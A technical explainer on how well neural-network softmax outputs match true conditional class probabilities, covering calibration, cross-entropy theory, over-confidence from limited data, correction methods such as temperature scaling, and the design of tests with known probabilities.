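# How well softmax outputs estimate conditional class probabilities, and which properties of the data make them worse

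## What a softmax output is and three ways to read it as a probability

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers today are deep neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers, called weights, that are learned from examples with known labels. The last step is usually the softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers, one per class, that sum to one. These numbers look like probabilities, and people often treat them that way, reading an output of 0.8 for "malignant" as an 80 percent chance of cancer. Whether that is sound depends on the network, its data, and what "an 80 percent chance" is taken to mean.

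### From logits to softmax outputs

The raw scores are called logits, one per class, and each can be any number, positive or negative. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax output for class k is

q(y=k|x) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms sum to one. Suppose a classifier for a car's camera has the classes "no creature", "person" and "animal", and its logits for one frame are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5. The exponentials are 20.09, 3.32 and 1.65, which sum to about 25.05, so the softmax outputs are 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07.

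The softmax output depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The difference between two logits is the log-odds the network gives to one class against the other, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For example, a horse with an 80 percent chance of winning has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour and log-odds of 1.39. At a 50 percent chance the log-odds are 0, and at 20 percent they are −1.39.

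The name "softmax" dates from Bridle's 1989 paper *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*. Bridle wanted a network's outputs to be a conditional probability distribution over classes, which meant they had to be positive and sum to one. The normalised exponential meets both conditions and keeps the rank order of the scores, which makes it a smooth version of picking the largest.

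These conditions are necessary but easy to meet. An untrained network with random weights satisfies them for every input. Doubling the logits for the camera frame changes the outputs to 0.967, 0.026 and 0.007, while halving the original logits gives 0.59, 0.24 and 0.17. These two sets and the original are all positive, sum to one and rank the classes in the same order, but at most one can be right about how often such frames contain a person, and the softmax formula does not determine which, if any. Pan, Kuo and colleagues (2021), who compared network outputs with known probabilities in *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators*, say only that the form of the outputs "suggests a probabilistic interpretation". Denker and LeCun (1990), in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, worked with networks whose outputs lacked even this form. They treated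 the trained network as a preprocessor and passed its outputs to ordinary statistical estimation. Softmax gives outputs the form of probabilities but does none of this estimation.

### The quantity the outputs should match

Reading the outputs as probabilities requires a quantity they could match, which is the true conditional probability p(y|x). This is the share of cases with exactly the input x that have label y, counted over the whole population rather than the training set. Hardly any two photographs are identical, so for photographs this share is an idealisation that nobody can count directly.

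Three other quantities determine it. The class prior p(y) is how common class y is before anyone looks at the input. The likelihood f(x|y) is how often the input x occurs among cases of class y. The input density f(x) is how often x occurs overall, which is the sum of f(x|y)p(y) over the classes. Bayes' rule joins them:

p(y|x) = f(x|y) p(y) / f(x).

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease, so the prior is 0.1. Test A is positive for 80 of the 100 ill patients and 180 of the 900 healthy ones, so the likelihood of a positive result is 0.8 among the ill and 0.2 among the healthy. Because the input has only two possible values, its density is a frequency, which for a positive result is 260/1,000 = 0.26. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of disease after a positive result as 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31, the same as counting 80 ill patients among 260 positives.

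Now add test B, which is positive for 90 percent of the ill and 10 percent of the healthy, whatever test A showed.

| Test A | Test B | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 72 | 18 | 0.80 |
| positive | negative | 8 | 162 | 0.05 |
| negative | positive | 18 | 72 | 0.20 |
| negative | negative | 2 | 648 | 0.003 |

If the input is test A alone, a patient with a positive result has a true conditional probability of illness of 0.31. If the input also includes test B, the same patient has a true conditional probability of either 0.80 or 0.05, depending on the result of test B. All three numbers are correct, and 0.31 is the average of the other two, weighted by the 90 and 170 patients behind them. The "true probability that this patient is ill" is therefore undefined until someone specifies the inputs it is conditional on. Philosophers of probability call this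 the reference class problem, because a case belongs to many groups and each group has its own frequency. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) points out that the same problem arises in machine learning whenever a probability is defined over a group of inputs treated as indistinguishable.

Log-odds make the effect of each test easy to follow, because on that scale Bayes' rule becomes addition. The prior contributes −2.20, a positive test A adds 1.39 and a positive test B adds 2.20. The total of 1.39 is the log-odds of 0.80. (The contributions of the two tests simply add up because, among the ill and among the healthy, neither result carries information about the other.)

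### What remains uncertain when the probabilities are known

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach from the given inputs. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, for example, the best strategy is to guess heads on every toss, which is still wrong 30 percent of the time. A classifier reaches the Bayes error by choosing the class with the highest p(y|x) for every input. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, call this rule the minimum-error Bayesian classifier. With test A alone, even patients who test positive are more often healthy than ill, so the best rule is to call everybody healthy, which is wrong for 100 patients in 1,000. With both tests, the best rule is to call a patient ill only when both are positive, which reduces the errors to 46 in 1,000.

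In a two-class problem, a classifier reaches this floor if its outputs fall on the same side of 0.5 as the true probabilities. A classifier that outputs 0.51 where the true probability is 0.80 makes the same decision as one that outputs 0.80. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the outputs are close to the true probabilities.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains when p(y|x) is known. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, and more sales records won't reduce this uncertainty. Adding location to the inputs can reduce it, as test B did for the patients.

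Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about p(y|x) itself, and it typically comes from having too few examples. Heiss and colleagues compare the two kinds of uncertainty to two panels of doctors. In one panel, every doctor finds the case too uncertain to diagnose, while in the other, the doctors give contradictory diagnoses. Averaging the opinions can give an even split for both panels, but more evidence about such cases could resolve only the second panel's disagreement. A single network's softmax output of 0.5 could come from either situation.

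Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the analysis. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model. The formal definitions are even less settled. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that each term is used for several different quantities. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the dichotomy, considers a case in which only two candidate models remain, each fully certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then extreme if it means disagreement between models, but almost absent if it means the number of models still possible. For judging a softmax output, it is enough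 to treat epistemic uncertainty as doubt about p(y|x) and aleatoric uncertainty as the doubt about the label that remains when p(y|x) is known.

### Three readings of an output of 0.8

If a network gives a patient an output of 0.8 for "ill", the weakest reading is that this patient is more likely to be ill than one with an output of 0.6 and less likely than one with 0.9. A clinic that can see only fifty people today and wants the fifty most likely to be ill needs only this ranking. The ranking can be right even when the values are wrong. In a two-class problem, for example, doubling all the log-odds changes 0.8 to 0.94 and 0.6 to 0.69 but keeps the patients in the same order.

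Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, found something close to this in practice. They trained a random forest to identify chemically active molecules. A random forest is a classifier whose output is the share of votes from many decision trees. They then used separate data to estimate the probability that a molecule with a given output was active. This probability was about 40 percent at an output of 0.3 and about 75 percent at 0.5. It rose steadily with the output up to about 0.9, but the two were far apart over most of the range.

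A second reading is calibration, which concerns groups of inputs. If the network is calibrated, 80 percent of the patients to whom it gives 0.8 are ill, so p(y|x) averages 0.8 over those patients. The probabilities for individual patients can still differ widely from that average. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that gives 0.6 to a group of people. The group could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20 percent do. The paper also constructs a calibrated classifier that reaches the best possible accuracy although its output differs from the true probability for every input. This classifier gives only 0.2 or 0.7, and the true probabilities vary around those values without crossing the decision threshold.

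With more than two classes, full calibration covers the whole list of outputs, not only the largest. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019), the source of the three camera classes, describes two classifiers that both give 0.9 to "no creature" for the same image, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". Checking only the top class would not distinguish these outputs, though a self-driving car might need to act quite differently on them.

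The strongest reading is that 0.8 equals p(y|x) for this particular input, so 80 percent of all patients with exactly these test results are ill. If this equality holds for every input, the other two readings follow. Ordering patients by output also orders them by true probability, and the average of p(y|x) over inputs with output 0.8 is 0.8, because p(y|x) is 0.8 for each of them.

Correct order and calibration do not imply each other. The random forest had roughly the right order but was not calibrated. A classifier that gives 0.1 to every one of the 1,000 patients is perfectly calibrated but does not rank them. A calibrated classifier can even rank people in the wrong order. If we add to the cancer example a second group with output 0.7 whose members all have a true probability of 0.7, the classifier is still calibrated, but it ranks people who certainly have cancer below people who may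 not have it.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a classifier is calibrated if it outputs the true class probabilities given any summary of the input, however crude. This explains why calibration is so easy to achieve. The outputs can range from the class priors, when the summary is a constant, to p(y|x), when the summary loses no information. The classifier that uses only test A lies in between. Its output of 0.31 is exactly right given the result of test A, but for a doctor who has both results, it is a calibrated average over patients whose probability is 0.80 and patients whose probability is 0.05.

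A network can also end up in that position when both tests are among its inputs. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that a model can ignore parts of the input and remain well calibrated, because it averages over cases that it fails to tell apart. The resulting error is called the grouping loss. Even if a classifier's outputs match observed frequencies perfectly, the match does not show how far an output of 0.8 is from the true probability for a particular patient.

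### Where the outputs have long served as p(y|x)

Some long-standing uses of classifiers need the strongest reading. In hybrid speech recognition, a network estimates the probability of each speech sound given a short stretch of audio. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how sounds follow one another, then combines these estimates into words. That model needs likelihoods f(x|y), so engineers divide the network's output by the class prior. By Bayes' rule, this gives f(x|y)/f(x), where f(x) is the same for every candidate sound. The division is valid only if the output is p(y|x).

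Particle physicists use a similar conversion to compare a signal with background. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, call it the likelihood-ratio trick:

f(x|y=1) / f(x|y=0) = [p(y=0) / p(y=1)] × [p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x)].

The priors here are those of the training data. If signal and background are equally common there, an output of 0.8 for the signal gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Near 0 or 1, an error of less than 0.01 in the output can change the ratio tenfold. For example, an output of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, while 0.999 gives 999.

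Researchers disagree about whether softmax outputs can be read as conditional class probabilities. Richard and Lippmann argued that they can, given enough training data, a sufficiently complex network and the correct class priors. In support, they proved that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the outputs equal p(y|x). Dyrland and colleagues hold that the outputs of deep networks "cannot be reliably interpreted as proper probabilities". They prefer to treat an output like a diagnostic test result, which has to be interpreted using a set of verified cases.

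In their drug-discovery data, a convolutional network's softmax gave extreme values in ranges of its raw scores where their own estimate fell back to 50 percent. The uncertainty band around that 50 percent was extremely wide, so it reflects a shortage of verified cases more than a measured frequency. Their estimate is also conditional on the network's output rather than the full input, so it tests calibration. The objection is compatible with the proof because it concerns trained networks, which may stop well short of the loss minimum that the proof locates.

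## What training on class labels guarantees, and what limited data takes away

A training set labels each patient as ill or healthy rather than giving a probability of illness. The network's target is one-hot, meaning 1 for the observed class and 0 for every other. A network can still learn an output of 0.8 from such targets, because some patients with the same test results are ill and others are healthy, and the loss averages over all of them.

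### Why the true probabilities give the lowest loss

For a single case, the cross-entropy loss is −log q(y|x), where y is the observed label and the logarithm is natural. Suppose 80 percent of the patients with certain test results are ill, and write q for the network's output for "ill". The average loss over these patients is

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q).

If 80% of patients are ill and the model gives each one a probability q of illness, the average log loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). This is 0.592 at q = 0.6, 0.500 at 0.8, 0.545 at 0.9 and 0.929 at 0.99. Moving from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the loss for each ill patient from 0.22 to 0.01 but raises it for each healthy patient from 1.61 to 4.61, so the average loss rises even though there are four times as many ill patients. The derivative, −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.8, where the loss is lowest.

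The same holds for any number of classes. The expected loss at an input x splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x) + Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)],

where the sums run over the classes. The first part is the entropy of the true probabilities. It depends only on the data and is one measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The other part is the KL divergence from p to q. In the example the entropy is 0.500, and an output of 0.9 adds a KL divergence of 0.044.

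The KL divergence is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y|x)/p(y|x) and averaging over the classes with weights p(y|x) gives −KL ≤ Σ q(y|x) − Σ p(y|x) = 1 − 1 = 0, and equality requires q(y|x) = p(y|x) for every class.

Averaging over inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives the loss for the whole population:

expected cross-entropy = ∫ f(x) · entropy of p(y|x) dx + ∫ f(x) · KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x)) dx.

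The network's weights affect only the second integral, which is zero when the outputs equal p(y|x) wherever inputs occur. Several groups, including Richard and Lippmann, published proofs of this around 1990. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if the true probabilities minimize its expected value.

The lowest expected loss is the average entropy, which is above zero when classes overlap. For the 1,000 patients with two tests, it is about 0.136. A training loss far below that would mean the classifier had fitted chance patterns in its sample.

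### The conditions behind the proof

A trained network can reach p(y|x) only if it can represent it. A classifier that cannot take test B into account has to give everyone with a positive test A the same output, and the loss is lowest when that output is the group's average, 0.31. If only ten patients had tested positive on both tests instead of 90, and eight of the ten were ill, the shared output would fall to 16/180, or 0.09, although the true probability for those ten would still be 0.80. Because of the factor f(x) in the second integral, errors at rare inputs add little to the loss, so when a network cannot fit all inputs well, its errors fall mostly on the rare ones. Where f(x) is zero, the loss does not constrain the output at all.

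Training must also reach the minimum of the loss. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, lowers the loss by changing the weights in many small steps, but the derivation does not ensure that it reaches the minimum for a deep network.

Regularisation, meaning any change to training that discourages extreme solutions, can change which outputs minimise the loss. Label smoothing, for example, takes a small share of the one-hot target and spreads it evenly over the classes. With a share of 10 percent and two classes, the loss is lowest at an output of 0.77 when the true probability is 0.80, and at 0.95 when it is 1.

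The proof assumes unlimited data, which no real application has. It concerns the average loss over the population, while training minimises the average over n examples. Almost every photograph appears only once among those examples, so the share of its appearances with a given label is either 0 or 1. By the same derivation, the training loss is lowest when the network outputs those 0s and 1s. Capacity then becomes a liability, because a network flexible enough to represent any p(y|x) can usually also reproduce every individual label.

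### Over-confidence without memorisation

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that over-confidence cannot be explained entirely by networks having more weights than examples. They studied logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds. This is equivalent to a two-class softmax with no hidden layers.

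Bai and colleagues study a case that satisfies every condition except unlimited data. Each input is d independent standard normal numbers. The labels follow the probabilities of some logistic regression, so the model can represent them exactly. Training on n examples reaches the exact minimum of the loss, with no regularisation. As n and d grow together with d/n fixed at a small value, every output above 0.5 exceeds the actual frequency of the label by an amount that converges to a positive number. For small d/n, this number is roughly C × d/n, where C depends on the output and on how strongly the inputs predict the label. By symmetry, outputs below 0.5 are too low.

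The over-confidence comes from two errors in the fitted weights. If we picture the weights as an arrow in d dimensions, the fitted arrow tends to be longer than the true one and to point in a slightly different direction. Among inputs with output q, the true log-odds have a normal distribution with

mean = (true length / fitted length) × cos θ × log[q/(1 − q)] and standard deviation = true length × sin θ,

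where θ is the angle between the arrows. Both the extra length and the angle pull the mean towards zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

If d = 100 and the true weight vector has length 1, the true probability is between 0.27 and 0.73 for about two thirds of inputs. With 2,000 examples, the formulas of Bai and colleagues give a fitted weight vector that is about 16 percent too long and 25 degrees off in direction. An output of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, but the true log-odds at such inputs average 1.71, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The true probability at these inputs is therefore about 0.84 on average, and it is between 0.78 and 0.89 for about two thirds of them. With 10,000 examples, the average true probability at an output of 0.90 is about 0.887.

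In simulations with d = 100 and between 4 and 100 examples per dimension, the measured gaps were almost identical to those predicted. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, so Bai and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10. It was over-confident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a softmax model, for which the regression had the correct form by construction.

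Over-confidence isn't inevitable, however. If d stays fixed while n grows, then under classical theory the gap is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues also constructed a non-logistic S-shaped curve for which the fitted model is slightly under-confident at outputs between 0.50 and 0.51.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, fitted a logistic model to labels that follow a probit curve, which has a similar shape but a different formula. In one noisy example, the gap at an output of 0.75 levelled off at about 0.001 as the data grew. The wrong formula therefore leaves an error that more data doesn't remove, but here it is tiny next to the effect of limited data.

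They also compared the logistic classifier with the best possible use of the same data, a Bayesian classifier that averages the predictions of all weight vectors, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. With ten examples per dimension and moderate noise, the two had error rates of 17.4 and 17.3 percent, while knowing the true weights would have given 14.8 percent. Yet the logistic classifier was clearly over-confident, whereas the Bayesian one is calibrated at any sample size. The logistic classifier's outputs are too close to 0 and 1 because training picks the single best-fitting set of weights and ignores others that fit almost as well, and not because limited data makes this unavoidable. Even the Bayesian outputs scatter widely around the true probabilities, and with very few examples they stay near 0.5.

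Regularisation can bring a logistic classifier closer to calibration, but too much makes it under-confident. Clarté and colleagues penalised large weights and chose the strength of the penalty by minimising either the cross-entropy or the number of errors on held-out data. Minimising the cross-entropy usually gave much less over-confidence, with almost no loss of accuracy. With more data and more noise, minimising the number of errors gave less over-confidence. In the cases they examined, the better-calibrated version also had more scatter around the Bayesian probabilities, so its estimates for individual inputs were not necessarily better.

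### When the outputs collapse to 0 and 1

With fewer examples per dimension, the training data become linearly separable, which means that some set of weights puts every training case on the correct side of 0.5. In the noisy example of Clarté and colleagues, this happens below about 2.4 examples per dimension. Doubling weights that separate the data always lowers the training loss, so the loss has no minimum. As the weights grow, the model becomes so over-confident that its outputs approach 0 or 1 for nearly every input, including new ones.

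Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) proved two theorems in *Deep Probability Estimation* about how the outputs change during training, again for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs and labels drawn from a logistic model. Early in gradient descent, the mean squared distance between the outputs and the true probabilities falls. But if d/n, the ratio of input numbers to examples, is above a threshold, the outputs eventually become 0 or 1 almost everywhere, with a probability that approaches one as the dataset grows. The threshold depends on how strongly the inputs predict the label. In a simulation with 500 examples and 500 input numbers, only one of which affected the label, the outputs first moved towards the true probabilities and then moved towards 0 or 1.

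The theorems don't cover deep networks, so Liu and colleagues built a dataset to test whether the same thing happens in them. They took photographs of faces labelled with the person's age and invented a disease whose risk depends on age. In the simplest version, the risk is age divided by 100, so a 40-year-old has a 40 percent chance of being ill. They used that probability to decide at random whether each person was ill. They then trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on 16,641 faces, using only the photographs and the outcomes, and compared its outputs on 2,329 other faces with the known risks.

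As a best case, the researchers drew new labels from the same risks for every pass through the training data. Over many passes, a person with a risk of 0.4 is labelled ill about 40 percent of the time, so there is no fixed label to memorise. The outputs on new faces were well calibrated. When the labels were drawn only once, the network eventually memorised them, and its outputs on new faces collapsed to 0 or 1. For a face with a risk of 0.5, either value is wrong by 0.5. Since the faces and the network were the same in both cases, the collapse must come from the fixed labels.

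Early stopping prevents the worst of this. It measures the cross-entropy on separate validation data after each epoch and keeps the weights from the epoch with the lowest value. The table gives the typical size of the remaining error for the five versions of the disease, as the square root of the mean squared difference between output and true risk. It also includes two further corrections, temperature scaling and CaPE, which the next part explains.

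| Version | True risk at age 20 and 60 | Labels redrawn | Early stopping | Early stopping and temperature scaling | CaPE (kernel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.107 | 0.205 | 0.165 | 0.132 |
| Sigmoid | 0.10, 1.00 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.227 |
| Centred | 0.42, 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Skewed | 0.08, 0.24 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Discrete | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.136 |

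In the linear version, early stopping leaves an error of about 0.2, nearly twice the error in the best case. The errors in the centred version are much smaller, but so are the differences in risk. An error of 0.069 there corresponds to a difference of about 21 years in age, as does an error of 0.205 in the linear version.

Some of the error in every column comes from the photographs rather than from training, because the known risk depends on age, which can only be estimated roughly from a photograph. This is clearest in the sigmoid version, where the risk climbs from 0.10 at age 20 to 0.94 at age 40, so misjudging someone's age by a few years changes the estimated risk a great deal. Even with redrawn labels, the error is 0.231. The difference between the early-stopping column and the best case is therefore a fairer measure of how much error fixed labels add.

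### Correcting the outputs

Temperature scaling is the most common correction for over-confidence. It leaves the trained network as it is and adjusts only the last step:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Compute the logits for a set of labelled validation cases that played no part in training.
3. Divide all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax.
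4. Choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the validation cases.
5. Divide the logits of every new input by the same T.

A temperature above 1 makes the outputs more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. For example, halving the camera frame's logits, which is the same as setting T = 2, lowered its top output from 0.80 to 0.59. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Because the method fits only one number, it needs little validation data and is unlikely to overfit it.

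Temperature scaling became standard after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. One of the paper's examples, as Bai and colleagues recount, was an image network whose top output averaged 87 percent but which was right only 72 percent of the time. Making networks deeper and wider increased the over-confidence even when it improved accuracy. Temperature scaling is a simpler form of Platt scaling, a 1999 method that also adds a constant to the rescaled score and can therefore correct outputs that are too high or too low overall.

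In logistic regression with 2,000 examples and 100 dimensions, dividing the log-odds by a temperature of about 1.3 turns an output of 0.90 into 0.84, the correct average for inputs with that output, and works about equally well at other outputs. But all of those inputs now get 0.84, while their true probabilities still range mostly from 0.78 to 0.89. The temperature removes the effect of the weight vector's length on calibration but leaves the vector's direction wrong.

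On the face data, temperature scaling helped noticeably only in the linear version. Platt scaling did slightly better than temperature scaling in all five versions, but neither method came close to the best case in the linear version. Temperature scaling also uses the same temperature for every input, which becomes a serious limitation when classes overlap for some inputs but not others.

Changing the training objective can make the outputs worse. Liu and colleagues tested a penalty on confident outputs. It helped in the linear version but raised the error from 0.063 to 0.109 in the skewed version, where all the true risks are low. The penalty pushes outputs away from 0 even when the true risk is close to 0.

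Their method, Calibrated Probability Estimation (CaPE), continues training from the early-stopped network. At intervals, it sorts the training faces by the network's current output and computes the share of ill people among faces with similar outputs. These shares replace the individual labels as targets for one epoch. Between these epochs, the network trains on the original labels, so it keeps learning to tell faces apart while the shares keep its outputs near observed frequencies. The shares are useful only once the outputs carry some information, and starting with an untrained network gave worse results.

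In the linear version, CaPE reduced the error from 0.205 to 0.132. An ensemble that averaged five separately trained networks reached 0.138 without any special training method. No method helped much in the skewed version.

Liu and colleagues also tried CaPE on three real problems, where nobody knows the true probabilities. They compared methods by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between output and outcome, because it had followed the true error most closely on the face data. CaPE lowered the score from 0.206 to 0.184 for predicting from radar images whether rain would increase, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.195. CaPE also lowered the score from 0.086 to 0.081 for car collisions and from 0.240 to 0.232 for cancer survival, with Platt scaling within 0.002 of CaPE both times. The cancer test set had only 158 samples, so that comparison is only weak evidence.

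### How current models compare

Large networks can be well calibrated. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Minderer and colleagues that transformer-based image classifiers tend to be well calibrated.

Language models provide more recent evidence. They are softmax classifiers that predict the next token in a text, and their classes are the possible tokens, which are words and word fragments. Pre-training, the first stage of their training, minimises cross-entropy on an enormous amount of text, which comes closer to the conditions of the proof than training on a small image dataset does. Companies then train the resulting base model further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

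*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares both stages for six models released in 2024 and 2025. It uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and records the probability of each answer letter. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these probabilities and the share of answers that are correct, taken over groups with similar probabilities.

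| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose in every case, by 1.8 percentage points for the larger Qwen3 model, while calibration got worse. The further training caused most of the decline in calibration, and the chat format caused a smaller part. Most of the published accuracies are consistent with a test of only about 285 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but calibration got worse in all six models.

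One possible reason, given the derivation, is that part of the further training is usually reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of minimising cross-entropy. Suppose answer A is right 80 percent of the time and B the other 20, and each correct answer earns one point. A model that answers A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise earns 0.68 points on average, while one that always answers A earns 0.8, so the model maximises its reward by giving A a probability of 1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues review other explanations, including reward systems that favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

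These measurements concern only calibration. An exam question has one correct answer, so given the question, the true probability of each option is 0 or 1. A well-calibrated output of 0.7 therefore reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limitations. Good calibration on exam questions doesn't show that the model can estimate the probability of an inherently uncertain event, such as a patient's survival.

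Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.19 to 0.34 in eight models that answer questions about medical images. They had each model answer every question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence, rather than reading the softmax outputs directly. The gap was no smaller in larger Qwen3-VL models, at 0.30 for the smallest, 0.34 for the middle one and 0.30 for the largest.

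In the same study, the models also stated their confidence as a number. For the mid-sized models, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of these numbers from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answer options, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. Like temperature scaling, it didn't change the order of the answers, so a wrong answer given with high confidence still ranked above a correct answer given with less. To change the ranking, Byun and colleagues had to add other information, such as a measure of whether the answer depended on the image.

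## Building a test in which the true probabilities are known

Ordinary test data contain one outcome for each input. If a classifier gives a patient a 0.8 probability of being ill and the patient turns out to be healthy, the output may still have been exactly right, since one in five patients with a true probability of 0.8 is healthy. Checking the output would require many patients with identical test results, and when the inputs are detailed there is usually only one.

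The average cross-entropy over the whole test set is the entropy of the true probabilities plus the KL divergence, and we can't separate the two using only the labels. A loss of 0.50 could come from a perfect classifier on cases that all have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, or from a classifier that gives only 0.61 to the correct class in cases where the outcome was certain.

To tell these apart, researchers need inputs whose true probabilities they know. They can generate the data from a formula, draw new labels for real inputs, simulate cases and describe them in text, or ask many people to label the same input.

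### Two measures of error

Researchers who know p(y|x) can compare it with q(y|x) at every input and average the errors. Common measures of error are the absolute difference, |p − q|, which is the simplest, and the KL divergence.

Absolute difference and KL divergence can rank the same errors differently. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.60 for a patient whose true probability of illness is 0.50, and 0.001 for a patient whose true probability is 0.05. The absolute differences are 0.10 and 0.049, so the first error is about twice as large. The KL divergences are 0.020 and 0.148, which makes the second error about seven times as large, because the classifier has turned a risk of 1 in 20 into 1 in 1,000. The first error matters more for forecasting how many beds a ward needs, but the second is more dangerous when deciding whom to send home without another test.

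The KL divergence is infinite if the classifier assigns probability 0 to a class that can occur, so researchers usually move extreme outputs slightly away from 0 and 1 before computing it. A small KL divergence guarantees a small absolute difference, since |p − q| is at most √(KL/2), but the reverse isn't true, as the example of the second patient shows.

### Generating the data from a formula

The easiest approach is to choose the class priors and the distribution of inputs within each class. The researcher draws a class, draws an input from that class's distribution, and computes p(y|x) with Bayes' rule. The researcher then trains the network on the inputs and class labels, but not the probabilities.

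Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, used a typical example. They drew 10,000 points on a plane, with a 60 percent chance of class 0 and a 40 percent chance of class 1. The points of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, centred at (0, 0) for class 0 and at (2, 2) for class 1. The log-odds of class 1 at a point (x₁, x₂) are

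log(0.4/0.6) + 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4.

At (1, 1), halfway between the centres, the two likelihoods are equal, so the probability of class 1 equals its prior, 0.40. At (1.5, 1), the probability is 0.64. The Bayes error is about 7.7 percent.

Such data are very easy to generate, and a researcher can change the prior or the overlap while holding everything else fixed. Pan and colleagues built generators for Gaussian data and for images of digits for this reason. Their main flaw is that the inputs may be far too simple. Here the log-odds are a weighted sum of two numbers, whereas a photograph has thousands, and nobody can write down their distribution. A network that recovers the probabilities for Gaussian clouds may therefore fail on photographs.

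### Drawing new labels for real inputs

Another approach keeps the real inputs and replaces only the labels. The researcher assigns each input a probability based on a recorded attribute, such as age, then draws the label at random with that probability. Liu and colleagues did this with photographs of faces and an invented disease. The dataset must record a suitable attribute, and the assigned probability only approximates p(y|x) because the network is given the photograph and not the attribute.

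A simpler version needs no extra attribute. With two classes, the researcher replaces each label, with probability r, by the result of a fair coin toss, which changes the true probability from p to (1 − r)p + r/2. If the photographs are so clear that p is always 0 or 1, an r of 0.4 turns these values into 0.2 and 0.8. Ushio and colleagues used an existing method of this kind, FeeBee, to check estimates of the Bayes error, which rises by the same formula. This kind of method is a narrow test of softmax outputs because clear inputs can have only two true probabilities, so it can't show whether a network distinguishes 0.6 from 0.9.

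### Writing simulated cases as text

Testing a language model requires written cases, which neither Gaussian clouds nor photographs provide. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations of peer review, company defaults and audits for covert messages. Each simulation generates a set of factors and uses a fixed rule to determine the outcome from them. A short memo then describes only some of the factors. Because the full set determines the outcome, all the uncertainty comes from the factors the memo omits.

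In the peer-review simulation, each paper scores 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight qualities, such as novelty, technical validity and clarity. The paper's total is a weighted sum of these scores, plus bonuses for two combinations of strengths. The weights depend on whether the work is theoretical, empirical or applied. The simulation then adds a random whole number from −5 to 5, which is zero 72 percent of the time and does not appear in any memo. It accepts the paper if the result is at least 11.5 and the paper has no serious technical flaw.

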